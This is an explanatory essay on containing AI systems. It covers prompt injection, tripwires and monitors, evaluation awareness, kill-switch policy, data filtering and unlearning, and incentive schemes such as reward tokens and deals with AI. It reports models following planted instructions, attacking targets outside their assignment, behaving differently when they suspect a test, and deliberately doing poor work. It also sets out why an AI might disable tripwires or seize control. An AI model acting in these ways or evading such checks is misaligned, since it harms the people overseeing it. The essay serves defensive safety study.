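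That is less encouraging for simulated worlds than it might seem, because a model can register something without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use in at least some of their layers. Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish between the two, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

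A treacherous turn depends on the system knowing whether a conversation is a test, which is only one bit of information. Operators therefore cannot count on present general-purpose models being ignorant of people or of AI testing. Limits on inputs are most useful today for withholding particular facts, such as passwords, private files and the details of the current set-up.

### Content that carries instructions

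A second reason to limit inputs applies even to a system with harmless goals. A language model receives its operators' instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so someone outside the box can try to redirect it by placing instructions in a web page, file or message. This attack is called prompt injection.

Training has made models much harder to redirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Gray Swan based on 1,810 attacks hidden in outside content. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that, on a different Gray Swan benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time, but attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt them succeeded 5 or 6 per cent of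 the time.

The risk of failure increases with repeated attempts, which is a good reason to restrict inputs as well as train the model. Like Turchin's rationing of questions, restricting an agent to a few trusted sources leaves fewer chances for failure. It also doesn't require the model to recognise attacks.

Local content can also contain instructions, so cutting the network connection does not remove the problem. OpenAI tested agents that had no internet access but could read a simulated message board where testers had posted instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the figures do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

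Developers therefore inspect inputs as well as restrict them. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, requests to outside tools pass through proxies, which can use a small, fast model to check the results before they reach the main model. Anthropic prefers to check live, despite the delay, because someone reading the logs later may see only that the agent made an authorised request, with no sign that outside content had prompted it.

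Approving a remote tool once is not enough, because its provider can change how it works afterward. Anthropic therefore keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory, and it advises customers to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. Even a trustworthy tool can deliver untrustworthy content. The principle of least privilege limits the harm this can do, since an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, whatever instructions it picks up.

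Anthropic expects stored memory to become a larger problem as agents keep more information between sessions, because an agent reloads any harmful instruction in its memory each time it starts. Anthropic suggests checking that memory at the start of a session. A developer can also have a separate agent read untrusted material and pass only structured facts, such as a date and a price, to the main agent. This narrows the channel, but it protects less if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would have trusted the original text.

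## Tripwires

Limits on what a system can reach, say and learn may have gaps that nobody has noticed. A tripwire can stop the system before such a gap leads to any harm.

Suppose a team tests an AI system on an air-gapped computer and puts a radio receiver next to it. This tripwire has four parts:

1. The signal is what the team measures, here the radio emissions near the computer.
2. The threshold is the level that counts as a sign of danger, such as twice the computer's normal emissions.
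3. The decision is the step from a crossed threshold to an order to stop. It can be automatic, or an engineer can look at the reading first.
4. The response is whatever stops the system, such as a breaker that cuts the power.

Each part can fail while the other three work. The receiver may miss some frequencies, the threshold may be so low that any passing phone crosses it, the engineer may wrongly attribute the signal to a phone, or the breaker may leave a backup battery connected.

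The threshold for a tripwire strongly affects how often it interrupts work and what it lets through, as figures for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4, and it simulated the model's work on 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. A monitoring model raised flags of severity 1 or 2 on 13.62 per cent of them. It raised 34 flags of severity 3 or higher, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking, and none of severity 4. A team that stopped work at severity 1 would be interrupted about every seventh task. Raising the threshold to severity 3 would reduce that to about every 1,600th task, but would let all milder misbehaviour pass.

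### What a tripwire can watch

Bostrom's behavioural, ability and content tripwires respond to different signals. In Danaher's IEET summary, one behavioural signal is a boxed system's attempt to communicate by radio. Bait can also elicit behavioural signals. Babcock and colleagues mention fake escape paths fitted with tripwires, and OpenAI runs a hacking exercise that includes a realistic service the model isn't permitted to access.

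A sudden improvement can set off an ability tripwire even if the model's ability is still low. For example, a team might test a model every week on finding software flaws. If the model scored 5, 6 and 7 per cent and then 30, the team would stop training and investigate, even though 30 per cent might not be dangerous in itself.

A content tripwire monitors what happens inside the system. Babcock and colleagues draw a related distinction between "semantic" tripwires, which depend on the meaning of the system's thoughts or plans, and "technical" ones, which do not. A check for plans to deceive the developers is semantic, while a check for whether the system has changed its own code is technical. A programmer can build the second check without understanding how the system thinks. In 2017 the researchers recommended starting with technical tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms advanced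 AI would use.

Language models have since made a simple semantic tripwire possible. They often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language, and a second model can check it for signs of trouble. But the written reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acted, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The company thinks a monitor could recognise many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. The content of the reasoning matters more in subtle cases, such as when a model deliberately does poor work, which looks much like honest mistakes.

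### Out of the system's reach

Babcock and colleagues add that all these kinds of tripwire must be designed so that the system cannot remove them or inspect them closely. They argue that a system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody shuts it down, so it has a reason to disable anything that might shut it down.

They compare a semantic tripwire to an assertion, a line of code that halts a program if a condition that should always hold is false. Unlike an ordinary assertion, which is part of the program it checks, a tripwire should sit in memory that the AI cannot read, with the detectors in the outer layers of the container. The AI would then have to breach an inner layer to reach them, and the breach could itself raise the alarm. Shutting the system down after each failed attempt also prevents the AI from building on its progress.

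The part of the rule that keeps a system from removing a tripwire is more secure than the part that keeps it from learning about the tripwire, because a barrier against removal works whatever the system knows. Babcock and colleagues thought the secrecy needed for the second part was feasible because researchers control everything a contained AI learns from, but this is hardly true of models trained on internet text. Developers can still hide particulars, such as exact thresholds, but they would be unwise to rely on a tripwire that becomes useless once the system knows it exists.

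Babcock and colleagues note that a tripwire might also need to hide some details of what happened from people, presumably because an engineer investigating an alarm could otherwise read a message from the AI meant to persuade them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a tripwire raises an alarm on 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of safe ones. It sounds accurate, but in a million runs the numbers work out as follows:

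| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(dangerous | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

False alarms outnumber real ones because safe runs are far more common than unsafe ones. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. Its monitor's highest severity level, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, has so far produced only false positives and alarms from deliberate tests of the monitor.

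The people who answer the alarms will learn that most are false. With these figures, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the first hundred alarms are all false, and by then many teams would have stopped checking carefully. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false positives, "to disastrous effect".

Yet the alarm is informative, since it raises the chance of danger about ninetyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. Whether to stop depends on what is at stake. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent and *c* the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

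*p* × *H* > *c*.

If an alarm has a 1 in 112 chance of being real, responding is justified only when the harm it would prevent is more than 112 times the disruption it causes. An hour's pause to investigate is often justified, but abandoning a project may not be. The first response should therefore be minor and easy to reverse, with more disruptive steps only as the evidence grows.

Better detection would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if a tripwire caught every dangerous run, only one alarm in 101 would be real. With detection unchanged, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about one alarm in 12 real. A second check on every alarm, equally accurate and with independent errors, would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but the two checks together would miss 19 dangerous runs instead of 10.

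However, independent errors are hard to get. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, reports an Anthropic experiment with 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Across ten trials, monitoring missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Repeating a check mostly misses the same attacks, so the second check should use a different kind of signal.

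### Adjusting until the alarm is silent

A team that takes an alarm seriously will usually change the system and test it again, which can make the tripwire worthless even though it seems responsible.

If 300 of 1,000 designs are unsafe, a tripwire that detects 80 per cent of the unsafe ones and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of the safe ones will leave 60 unsafe designs and 665 safe ones unflagged. About 8 per cent of the designs it does not flag are therefore unsafe, down from 30 per cent of the original 1,000.

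Now suppose the team adjusts its designs in response to alarms, and the adjustments remove the signs of danger more readily than the danger. If detection falls to 40 per cent, the tripwire misses 180 unsafe designs, and about 21 per cent of the designs that raise no alarm are unsafe. If detection fell to 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would be no evidence of safety, and the figure would return to 30 per cent.

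Adjustments may also do some good. Suppose they make half the unsafe designs safe but still halve the chance of detecting the rest. The designs that don't set off the alarm then include 90 unsafe ones and about 808 safe ones, so 10 per cent are unsafe. Discarding every design that set off the alarm would have been slightly better, leaving 8 per cent unsafe. But discarding a design is expensive, and a team with only one will be strongly tempted to repair it.

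Repeating a test causes trouble even if nobody changes anything between runs. If the tripwire's misses are random, an unsafe design has a 20 per cent chance of passing one test, but a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. A team should therefore decide in advance how many runs it will make and count all of them.

The best protection is to keep some tests away from the people and programs that adjust the system. A final test then measures the danger itself, as long as nobody has tuned the system to pass it. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI follows part of this advice by stating which alignment tests it built after training. Once a team changes the system because of a held-back test, that test is no longer independent and the team needs a new one.

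### When the system recognises a test

Ability tests and bait reveal little if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. Models can often tell tests from real use when asked, and they increasingly mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

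The rate depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI built simulated coding tasks from real past conversations and had the model produce only the next turn. In these tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severity-3 flags than its predecessor. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement.

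Such counts miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, which Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5, so the company also examines its models' internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how the choices changed or by how much, which readers need to know to adjust their confidence in the results.

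In the worst case, a dangerous system would behave well whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised half of the tests, a tripwire that would otherwise detect 80 per cent of unsafe designs would detect only 40 per cent. This is the same detection rate as in the second case of the calculation above, where 21 per cent of the designs that did not trigger the tripwire were unsafe, but here the rate falls without anyone adjusting anything.

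Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and in some of them the model attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be simulated, the alarm is partly false. But a model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated is still dangerous if it can be mistaken, and the institute points to real incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their assignment.

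A tripwire that operates all the time does not need to catch the model by surprise. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with software tools, both inside the company and for customers. The model may know about the monitoring, but it has no unmonitored period to wait for. The monitor must still recognise misbehaviour, and it raises more false alarms as it covers more ordinary work.

### Who stops the system, and how fast

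An automatic shutdown is fast, but with a hundred false alarms for each real one, it would repeatedly interrupt useful work. A person can dismiss the false alarms, but reviewing them takes time and the person may be wrong.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring tools, which are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test. They must therefore pause when they are unsure, whereas under many procedures work would continue until someone had proved the danger.

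The process can still take an hour from detection. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. An hour may be enough for trouble that builds up slowly. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before its models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. But an hour would be too long to prevent a single destructive command. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

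Automatic responses are easier to accept when they are limited in scope. Scribner describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. A false alarm that stops one request does little harm, so a company can set a low threshold for stopping a request and a high one for stopping everything.

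Stopping a system becomes much harder once it runs on many computers. A large model may be spread over thousands of machines, and an escaped one may have made copies of itself. Suppose there are 100 copies and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one, independently of the rest. Their chance of stopping all 100 is only about 37 per cent, and a single surviving copy may be able to make more.

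### The kill-switch debate of September 2026

These problems became a public issue in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. President Trump said that people would "always have something to stop" dangerous systems.

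Much of the disagreement was about what a kill switch is. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer security professor Nicolas Papernot defined it as the ability to interrupt an AI agent's action. By that definition, many already exist. In the more ambitious sense, a kill switch is a device that could stop any AI system anywhere.

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND distinguished the two meanings in an interview with Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* He said it was "probably technically trivial" for a company that controls the servers to cut their power or network connection, but "almost impossible" to do so worldwide. He thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. This seems right as long as the operators know where the system is running, so a kill switch depends on monitoring its location.

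Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, described a way to extend the switch by building it into data-centre chips. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came, so nobody would have to get a shutdown command through to a system that may be resisting. The Center for a New American Security had proposed a similar scheme in 2024, in which chips would run only with a valid licence. It said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all advanced chips. A fault in the signal, or an attack on whoever sends it, could also stop hospitals and power companies that depend on the same chips.

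Eran Kahana, a legal scholar at Stanford, preferred to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Kahana argued that these controls are useless unless companies have decided beforehand how they will respond. Vermeer objected that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because shutting down loses them money and weakens their competitive position. Better hardware would not answer either objection, because both concern companies' decisions.

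The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is meant to settle the decision in advance. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut their systems down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and ignoring the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in mid-September.

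The bill lists steps milder than shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that shutdown should be a last resort.

The definition of a covered incident sets a legal threshold. One trigger, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, would come very late. Others can come earlier, such as interference with a shutdown order or concealment from a monitor. However, the definition excludes structured testing, so it is unclear how the law would treat a system that breaks out of a test. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers current proposals dangerously unclear about who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

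### Tripwires in company policy

In AI policy, "tripwire" also means a level of capability that triggers new safety duties. Bostrom's ability tripwire is similar but would shut the project down, whereas a policy tripwire requires the developer to add safeguards before continuing. A system can cross a policy tripwire without having misbehaved.

OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has such a level for hacking, called "Critical". A model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing it at every stage. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that point to work out further protections.

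In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model presented a Critical risk and that it had paused some training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and wider monitoring. The tripwire led to a pause and new safeguards, but it delayed the model only by weeks.

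It is less clear whether the tripwire worked in time. In July, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that the models behind the Hugging Face breach might already have reached a level that required a pause. OpenAI's August finding concerned Astra, which the company said was not involved in the breach. Outsiders could not easily settle the question, because OpenAI runs the tests, interprets the results and writes the policy. A pause would also hurt its business, so it has a reason to place a borderline model below the threshold.

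## Reducing the system's abilities and rewarding compliance

Stunting is meant to keep a skill below the level that would set off an ability tripwire. Incentive methods give the system a reason not to misuse the skill, without limiting it.

### Slower, smaller and narrower systems

Operators can stunt a system by limiting its computing power, memory, speed, training data or freedom to modify itself. A system running at a hundredth of human speed needs about four days to do an hour of human thinking, which gives supervisors time to examine each step. But it still reaches the same conclusions eventually, and the delay helps only if supervisors use it. A memory limit also restricts which conclusions the system can reach, because a long plan requires storing intermediate results. Cutting computing power during training has a more lasting effect than cutting it during use, because a poorly trained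 model does not improve on a faster machine.

To limit self-modification, operators can make the system's program and parameters read-only while it runs. The system then stays at the level of ability they tested, which is why Turchin prioritized this kind of limit over isolation. The limit has to cover more than the system's own files, because a system that can write and run software might build a more capable program without changing itself.

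All these limits face Bostrom's dilemma that a system stunted too little is still dangerous, while one stunted too much is no longer useful. A safe level of ability exists for a given job only if the job requires less ability than overcoming the limits does. Operators also have to measure the system's ability precisely enough to keep it in the gap between the two. That gap may be wide for translating manuals, but there may be none for AI research, because the skills that make a system a good researcher are the ones it would need to improve itself.

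The dilemma is less severe if developers can adjust abilities separately. For example, a model that was excellent at chemistry but very poor at hacking could be useful without putting its containment at risk. The obvious way to build one is to leave hacking out of its training data.

Bostrom doubted that this would work reliably. Danaher's IEET summary gives the example of an AI allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry. Those facts may imply others that the developers meant to withhold, or be useful in fields the developers did not consider. A very intelligent system could also work out much by deduction alone. Language models have already shown a mild form of the problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

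### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without such cuts. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

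*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot dealt with its model's hacking ability, which had improved steadily as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming material.

The company then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released model and 33.3 per cent for the older K3.

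The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without the cuts the model scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so they removed only about a sixth of that gain. This is probably because Moonshot deliberately kept the model's understanding of code, and attacking software requires much the same understanding as repairing it. The cuts also came late, when K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by removing the material from the beginning.

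AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. By its own count it succeeded, because DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. But a rule defined relative to other models sets no fixed limit, because it lets each company release a more dangerous model once a competitor has done so.

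### Filtering before training and unlearning after it

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Data filtering removes chosen material from this text before pretraining starts, and unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

A model that answers badly may lack the knowledge or merely fail to show it. To find out which, researchers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the missing subject. If it recovers almost at once, the knowledge was probably still there. This test matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can fine-tune. It also helps developers who keep their models private, because if a model still does badly after further training, that is evidence that it lacks the ability and isn't just underperforming in tests.

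O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A program flagged documents containing suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

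The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, and most of that gap remained after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier methods altered models after they were trained, and fine-tuning typically undid the changes within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened the unlearning method O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

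O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to get. The collection they used, together with related test material, cost its makers more than $200,000.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that one sentence on a forbidden subject wouldn't remove a useful article from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

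Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is surprising because a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to be bad at recognising questions it should refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried a more active method, also with medicine. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters.

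| Method | When it acts | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Before pretraining | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | After pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | Before or during pretraining | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with active suppression | During pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

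Restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning after active suppression as after filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much. But fine-tuning undid every method within the limits of the test, and 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data.

These figures seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, but the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked specific questions about a narrow subject, which a model can answer only if it has learned the particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles in general, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary. In their own tests with medical questions, the suppressed model still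 did worse than the filtered one when the fine-tuning ended. So after filtering, a model seems to regain general familiarity with a field much sooner than it learns the particular facts.

Filtering also does not prevent a model from using facts that someone supplies later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. An unlearning method reduced this ability, so the two approaches complement each other, though no combination withstood every test. This weakness is a version of Bostrom's worry about stunting a system too little, because a system that can understand the missing knowledge needs only a source for it. Data filtering therefore works best when operators also control what the system can read.

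O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because it requires particular facts but also skill at reasoning about code, which a model can learn from almost any programming text. That would explain why filtering left K3.1 Pro with most of its ability. Size may matter too, because K3.1 Pro has hundreds of times as many parameters as the models in the filtering experiments. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that filtering from the start would do more in a large model, but nobody has published such a test at that scale.

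### Social integration

If a system is still able to do harm, operators can try to give it reasons not to. Bostrom's first incentive method, social integration, relies on the arrangements that restrain people and companies. A company usually keeps its contracts even when it would otherwise gain by breaking one, because courts can fine it and customers can leave. An AI that operated among agents of similar power might obey laws for the same reason, whatever its goals.

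The method assumes that the other AI systems can detect a violation and are together strong enough to punish it. Suppose ten systems start out equally powerful. If one doubles its power every month and the others every two months, it will match the other nine combined in a little over six months, after which they can no longer force it to obey the law.

Social integration can also fail without any one system becoming more powerful than the others. If only very capable AI systems can restrain one another, an agreement between them removes the restraint. A balance of power protects only those who contribute to it, so ten systems could obey the law and honour every contract among themselves while ignoring the interests of people, who would no longer have enough power to penalise them.

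### Reward tokens

Another of Bostrom's methods rewards the AI with secret random numbers and needs no balance of power among AI systems. Before building the AI, the operators generate the numbers and store them securely. They give the AI the final goal of receiving the numbers and hand them out one at a time for good conduct. If the AI tries to seize the numbers, the operators destroy them. An AI that wanted a high score on a screen might find a way to change the score, but it cannot work out a random number it has never seen.

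Bostrom also specified how much each token should be worth. The first gives the AI 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have, the second gives 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Let *R* be the utility still to come. The next token is worth 0.99*R*, and all later ones together are worth 0.01*R*. Suppose the AI always believes that defecting carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries a risk below 1 per cent. Defecting then costs it more than

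0.01 × 0.99*R* = 0.0099*R*.

Defecting could gain at most 0.01*R*, the value of all later tokens, and only if cooperating would have earned none of them. An AI therefore does better to cooperate if it expects cooperation to bring more than 1 per cent of that later value. The steep decline in value makes long-term plans unappealing. The calculation also assumes that a lost token is lost for good. If the next token could replace it, defecting would risk only a delay.

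The scheme requires the AI to trust the people who hold the tokens. According to Danaher's summary, the AI may doubt them because they could make mistakes, become incapacitated or lose power to someone who stops giving out tokens. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of receiving its next token still gains something by making the supply safer. If it decides that the supply is safest when people can no longer interrupt it, the reward meant to keep it obedient would give it a reason to take control.

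The operators also need to know when the AI has earned a token. If they cannot tell whether its advice is good for them in the long run, they will reward advice that looks good. Bostrom thought people might often be unable to tell, and the problem gets worse as the AI's tasks get harder.

### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's last doubt about the tokens was that an AI might suspect it is in a computer simulation, which could change its calculations in ways that are hard to predict. With anthropic capture, operators try to use this suspicion, since the AI may obey in the hope of a reward from the simulation's makers, even if no such makers exist. The name refers to anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about one's own place in the world, not to the company Anthropic.

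How strong the suspicion has to be depends on the AI's ambitions. Imagine an AI with modest goals that values obedience at 95 and a successful takeover at 100. If it is in a simulation, obedience still brings 95 but an attempted takeover brings 0, because the makers switch it off. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. It obeys when

95 > (1 − *s*) × 100,

which is true if *s* is above 5 per cent. An AI with unlimited ambitions might value obedience at only 1. It would then obey only if *s* were above 99 per cent. Anthropic capture could therefore restrain an AI that is easily satisfied, but that is the kind of AI that other incentives would restrain too.

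The method assumes that the AI expects the simulation's makers to reward obedience to its operators, but the AI has little reason to expect this. The makers might be studying what AI systems do when they rebel, or might have no interest in the AI. The method also fails if the AI cares only about the real world, because it then ignores what happens to it in a simulation and acts as though it were outside one.

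Behaviour in safety tests also gives reason to doubt anthropic capture. In the incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute cited, models described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their assignments. They apparently believed that actions in a simulation have no consequences, whereas anthropic capture requires an AI to believe that somebody is judging it. Operators cannot reliably control which of these an AI believes, so they cannot count on it to behave as they want when it suspects a simulation.

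### Deals with AI systems

Reward tokens work only if developers can make the AI want them. Recent proposals would instead reward cooperation with something the AI already wants. For example, a developer might promise computing time to a model that admits its goals differ from the ones its training was meant to produce.

Carlsmith favours offering resources that are useful for almost any goal. He adds that a developer could promise to find out what a model wants once better tools exist, and reward it then. The developer might also be able to use those tools to identify which models had really cooperated, and rewarding only those models would keep the offer from benefiting the others. Carlsmith is more confident about rewards that can be delivered soon than about promises for the distant future. He is wary of threatening AI systems with penalties, on moral and practical grounds.

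Such an offer is weaker if the AI doubts that the operators will deliver the reward. In the earlier example, a guaranteed reward worth 40 meant that the AI needed a 60 per cent chance of success before rebelling, up from 20 per cent. If the AI thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the operators will deliver, the same reward is worth 10 and the threshold is 30 per cent.

An AI has good reasons to doubt its developers' offers of reward. They control most of what it sees and often test it in invented situations, so a generous offer may look like another test. It also can't take them to court if they don't pay. In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed to change this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They argued that humans and AI systems would then each have more to gain from continued trade than from attacking the other.

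The main objection is that courts can enforce a contract only against someone weaker than the state. As an AI's chance of a successful takeover approaches certainty, the operators have to offer it about as much as it could take by force, and they may not have that much to give. An offer therefore binds the AI only while the operators hold power that it lacks. But that power also makes the operators' promise harder to believe, because the AI cannot force them to keep it. A trustee who holds the payment could reassure the AI, but would not stop it from breaking the agreement once it was strong enough.

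The objection is decisive against relying on a deal to restrain a superintelligence, but it has much less force against an exchange in which a weaker system immediately provides something it cannot take back. If a model reveals a flaw in its own training and the developers can confirm it, they keep the benefit whatever the model does later. They get no such lasting benefit from a model's promise to behave well once it is more powerful.

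## Why safeguards are layered

Every safeguard described so far can fail. Engineers misconfigure air gaps, gatekeepers get tired, tripwires miss things, and a stunted system may regain an ability. Most authors therefore recommend defence in depth, using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

How much layering helps depends on what the safeguards have in common. Three layers that each fail one time in ten are together a hundred times safer than one layer if their failures are independent, but might be only about five times safer if they share weaknesses.

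### From reactors and computer networks

The nuclear industry used defence in depth long before anyone applied it to AI. As Yllera (2017) recounts in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, the term acquired a better definition after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and a 1988 report first described five levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still uses five in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). In outline, they are:

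1. Sound design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control systems detect deviations and correct them.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Further measures limit a severe accident that those systems fail to stop.
5. Emergency services protect people if radioactive material escapes.

The IAEA's standard is that an error or breakdown at one of these levels, or a combination of failures at several, should not weaken the next.

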